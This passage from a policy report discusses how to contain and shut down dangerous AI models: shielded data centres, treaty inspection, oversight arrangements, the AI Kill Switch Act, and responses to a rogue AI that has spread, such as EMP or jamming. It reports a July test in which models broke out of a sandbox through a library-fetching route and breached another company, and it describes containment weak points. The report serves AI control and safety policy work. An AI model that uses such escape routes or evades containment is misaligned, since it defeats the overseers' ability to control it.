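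The operator would also have to shield many sites. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and a thief needs only one copy of the weights. Money for security would do more good spent on encrypting the weights, splitting the service into parts with lower caps and checking outgoing traffic.

Some isolated services may still justify a shield. RAND's design for highly secure data centres would serve a restricted group of users, such as a national security agency. But a service open to everyone is hard to run at SL5. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a laboratory at that level could keep running its models for users at all.

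### A laboratory training a model with critical cyber capability

"Critical" is the highest level on OpenAI's scale of dangerous capabilities. In cybersecurity, it covers models that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model would be valuable to a hostile state, and it might find weaknesses in its own containment.

Campus Technology reports that after strengthening its security requirements, OpenAI put more controls on its Astra models, including isolated test environments, encryption and restricted network access. But its training environment still has some outside connections, so shielding all its training racks now would protect against a wireless route that an attacker has little reason to use.

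A small cluster used for the most dangerous tests is a better place to start with physical containment. OpenAI describes its approach as three safeguards that reinforce one another: monitoring, alignment (which makes harmful actions less likely) and security measures that limit what a model can reach. Some tests deliberately weaken a model's refusals to see what it can do, as OpenAI did in the July test that ended in the Hugging Face breach, and these tests have to rely more on security measures.

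Such tests are also easier to isolate than general research. AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box* explains that the July sandbox had one route outward, a service that fetched software libraries from public collections. Staff could have removed that route by bringing in a copy of the libraries on a disk. Even if the first eight-rack enclosure cost ten times MIRI's upper estimate for parts, that would be less than 5% of the price of the racks.

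The amount of shielding should depend on the adversary. Once staff have removed every radio, a model acting alone would have only stray emissions to work with. A modest enclosure with 50 dB of shielding would give a wide margin against the emissions in the earlier example. Defending against a state that had planted a transmitter would require a welded room and perhaps a jammer. A laboratory could build the modest enclosure first, measure its shielding, and use the results to decide whether the larger expense is worthwhile.

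### A site under treaty inspection

A treaty site comes closest to the case that MIRI designed for, with monitors already on the cables and some tolerance for a small leak. The condition it still lacks is a measured benefit from containment. A prototype could be used to measure that benefit for a small part of the cost of a treaty regime, and rival states could each send a team to attack it. They would learn more from this than from arguing over a desk study, and could do it before agreeing on any limits.

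The inspected state would worry that a rival's jammers were secretly transmitting stolen information. MIRI wants the jammers to send noise that the data centre's owner cannot predict, but well-encrypted data looks just like such noise, so the owner could not tell them apart from the signal. The owner could reduce the risk by examining the jammers before installation and adding a second shield around the first. Each side would then control one barrier, which may be easier to agree on than a system that either side controls alone.

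### Who should decide, and who should check

A developer knows its own models best and can act fastest, but delays also hurt it, which gives it a reason to judge a model safe enough, or a shield good enough, on doubtful evidence. The SL5 draft leaves accreditation to the developer's own security staff, so nobody outside the company has to agree.

An outside auditor allowed to test without notice could fix part of this problem, but could only determine whether the room meets a requirement. Someone else has to decide which models belong in the room, and if each developer decides for itself, the most cautious developer still pays more than its rivals.

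A regulator could set the same threshold for everyone, but it should make that threshold public. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the director of the NSA uses secret criteria to decide which advanced models come under a voluntary government review. As AI Central notes, a developer can cross the threshold without knowing where it is. That may be tolerable for a review of up to 30 days, but a developer cannot plan a building without knowing the threshold.

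The US government has also restricted AI systems under laws written for other purposes. AI Central reports that the Commerce Department used its export-control powers in June to suspend worldwide access to two Anthropic models. An agency can do that quickly in an emergency, but export law is an awkward basis for deciding how much shielding a facility needs.

For a laboratory, the most sensible arrangement is that a regulator sets the threshold for containment, the developer designs the containment and an independent firm tests it. The regulator should also receive reports of failures, because without them it would have little evidence for raising or lowering the threshold. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including incidents with models used only inside the company.

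A treaty needs an inspectorate with members from rival states, because neither side would accept the other's regulator as a neutral judge. Inspectors should be able to report a suspected violation without proving it first, since innocent discrepancies are likely. A separate body could then decide what the finding means.

### Shutdown under the AI Kill Switch Act

The main U.S. bill on controlling dangerous AI systems, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), concerns shutdown and does not require isolation. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. PolicyRisk's page tracking the bill still listed it as in committee in late August. Lieu has said that Congress needs to pass it this year (Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

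The bill applies to companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The system must also have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users, stop the model from running and shut it down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to do so, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

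A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but this would not suspend the order. It could also go to a federal appeals court. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. By comparison, leaving 100 groups of racks idle costs about $2 million a day, not counting lost revenue. The government would check compliance through audits, data from the system or on-site inspections.

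The bill covers the laboratory case poorly. It would not apply to a company that used its models only for its own research, although the Task Force is preparing for a situation close to that. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July breach began in a structured test, so OpenAI could argue that the bill would have excluded it. A regulator could reply that the test ended when the models broke into another company.

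Shutdown and isolation support each other. Turning off a data centre stops a model only if no copy is running elsewhere, and isolation makes such a copy less likely. But an air gap blocks remote shutdown commands. An isolated site would therefore need trained staff with a power switch, or a one-way line that could carry a stop signal in and nothing out. On-site inspection would suit such a site better than a live data feed to the government, because the feed would reopen a route out.

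### When the system is already running elsewhere

Some proposals are meant to stop an AI system that has already spread beyond one site. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a RAND paper (Vermeer, 2025), considers exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. The pulse could wreck power grids without stopping the AI system. Its field could reach 50,000 volts per metre outdoors, but a room with 100 dB of shielding at the relevant frequencies would reduce that to 0.5 volts per metre, well below the 3 that ordinary computer equipment commonly has to withstand. If the room's power filters also survived, the data centre could keep running on its own power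 while nearby hospitals lost theirs. Vermeer considers it better to cut the power to particular data centres or a region if the targets are known.

Vermeer does not assess regional radio jamming, but it would also mainly affect people. Data centres exchange most of their data through optical fibre, which jamming does not affect, while police, ambulance crews and phone users depend on radio. Shutting down the internet would affect the fibre traffic, but Vermeer doubts that anyone could do it completely. The world has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private networks. Disabling the servers that translate website names into numerical addresses might be easier, but a capable AI system could use the numbers directly, while the people trying to stop it would lose much of their ability to coordinate.
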